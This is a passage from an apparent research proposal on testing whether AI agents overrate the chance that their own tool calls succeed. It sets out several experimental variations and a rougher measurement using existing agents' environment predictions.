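Forecasts should come from the probability the model assigns to a success message right after its own call, as well as from asking it. The true rate should not appear in the prompt, because Cho and Koshiyama found that models simply repeat a rate the scenario states. Several variations would then separate the causes:

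- **A tool that works only 30% of the time.** With the same rewards, conditioning on success raises the forecast to 98%. A model that has merely become too sure of the likeliest result would go below 30%.
- **A random detail that doesn't affect the reward**, such as which of two servers replies. Conditioning on success leaves its forecast alone.
- **A visible cause.** If the type of record determines whether the fast tool works, and the agent can see the type, the optimism should disappear.
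- **Finished runs.** If the agent also overrates runs whose tool results it has already read, or another agent's runs, expected luck is not the main cause.

A rougher version could use existing agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) finds where a model's reasoning predicts what the environment will return and compares the prediction with the real response. Training the model to predict its environment raised accuracy from 69.9% to 78.3% on command-line tasks. To look for optimism, one would also measure what share of the wrong predictions were more favorable than the actual result, and check whether that share is higher for tools whose results vary between calls.
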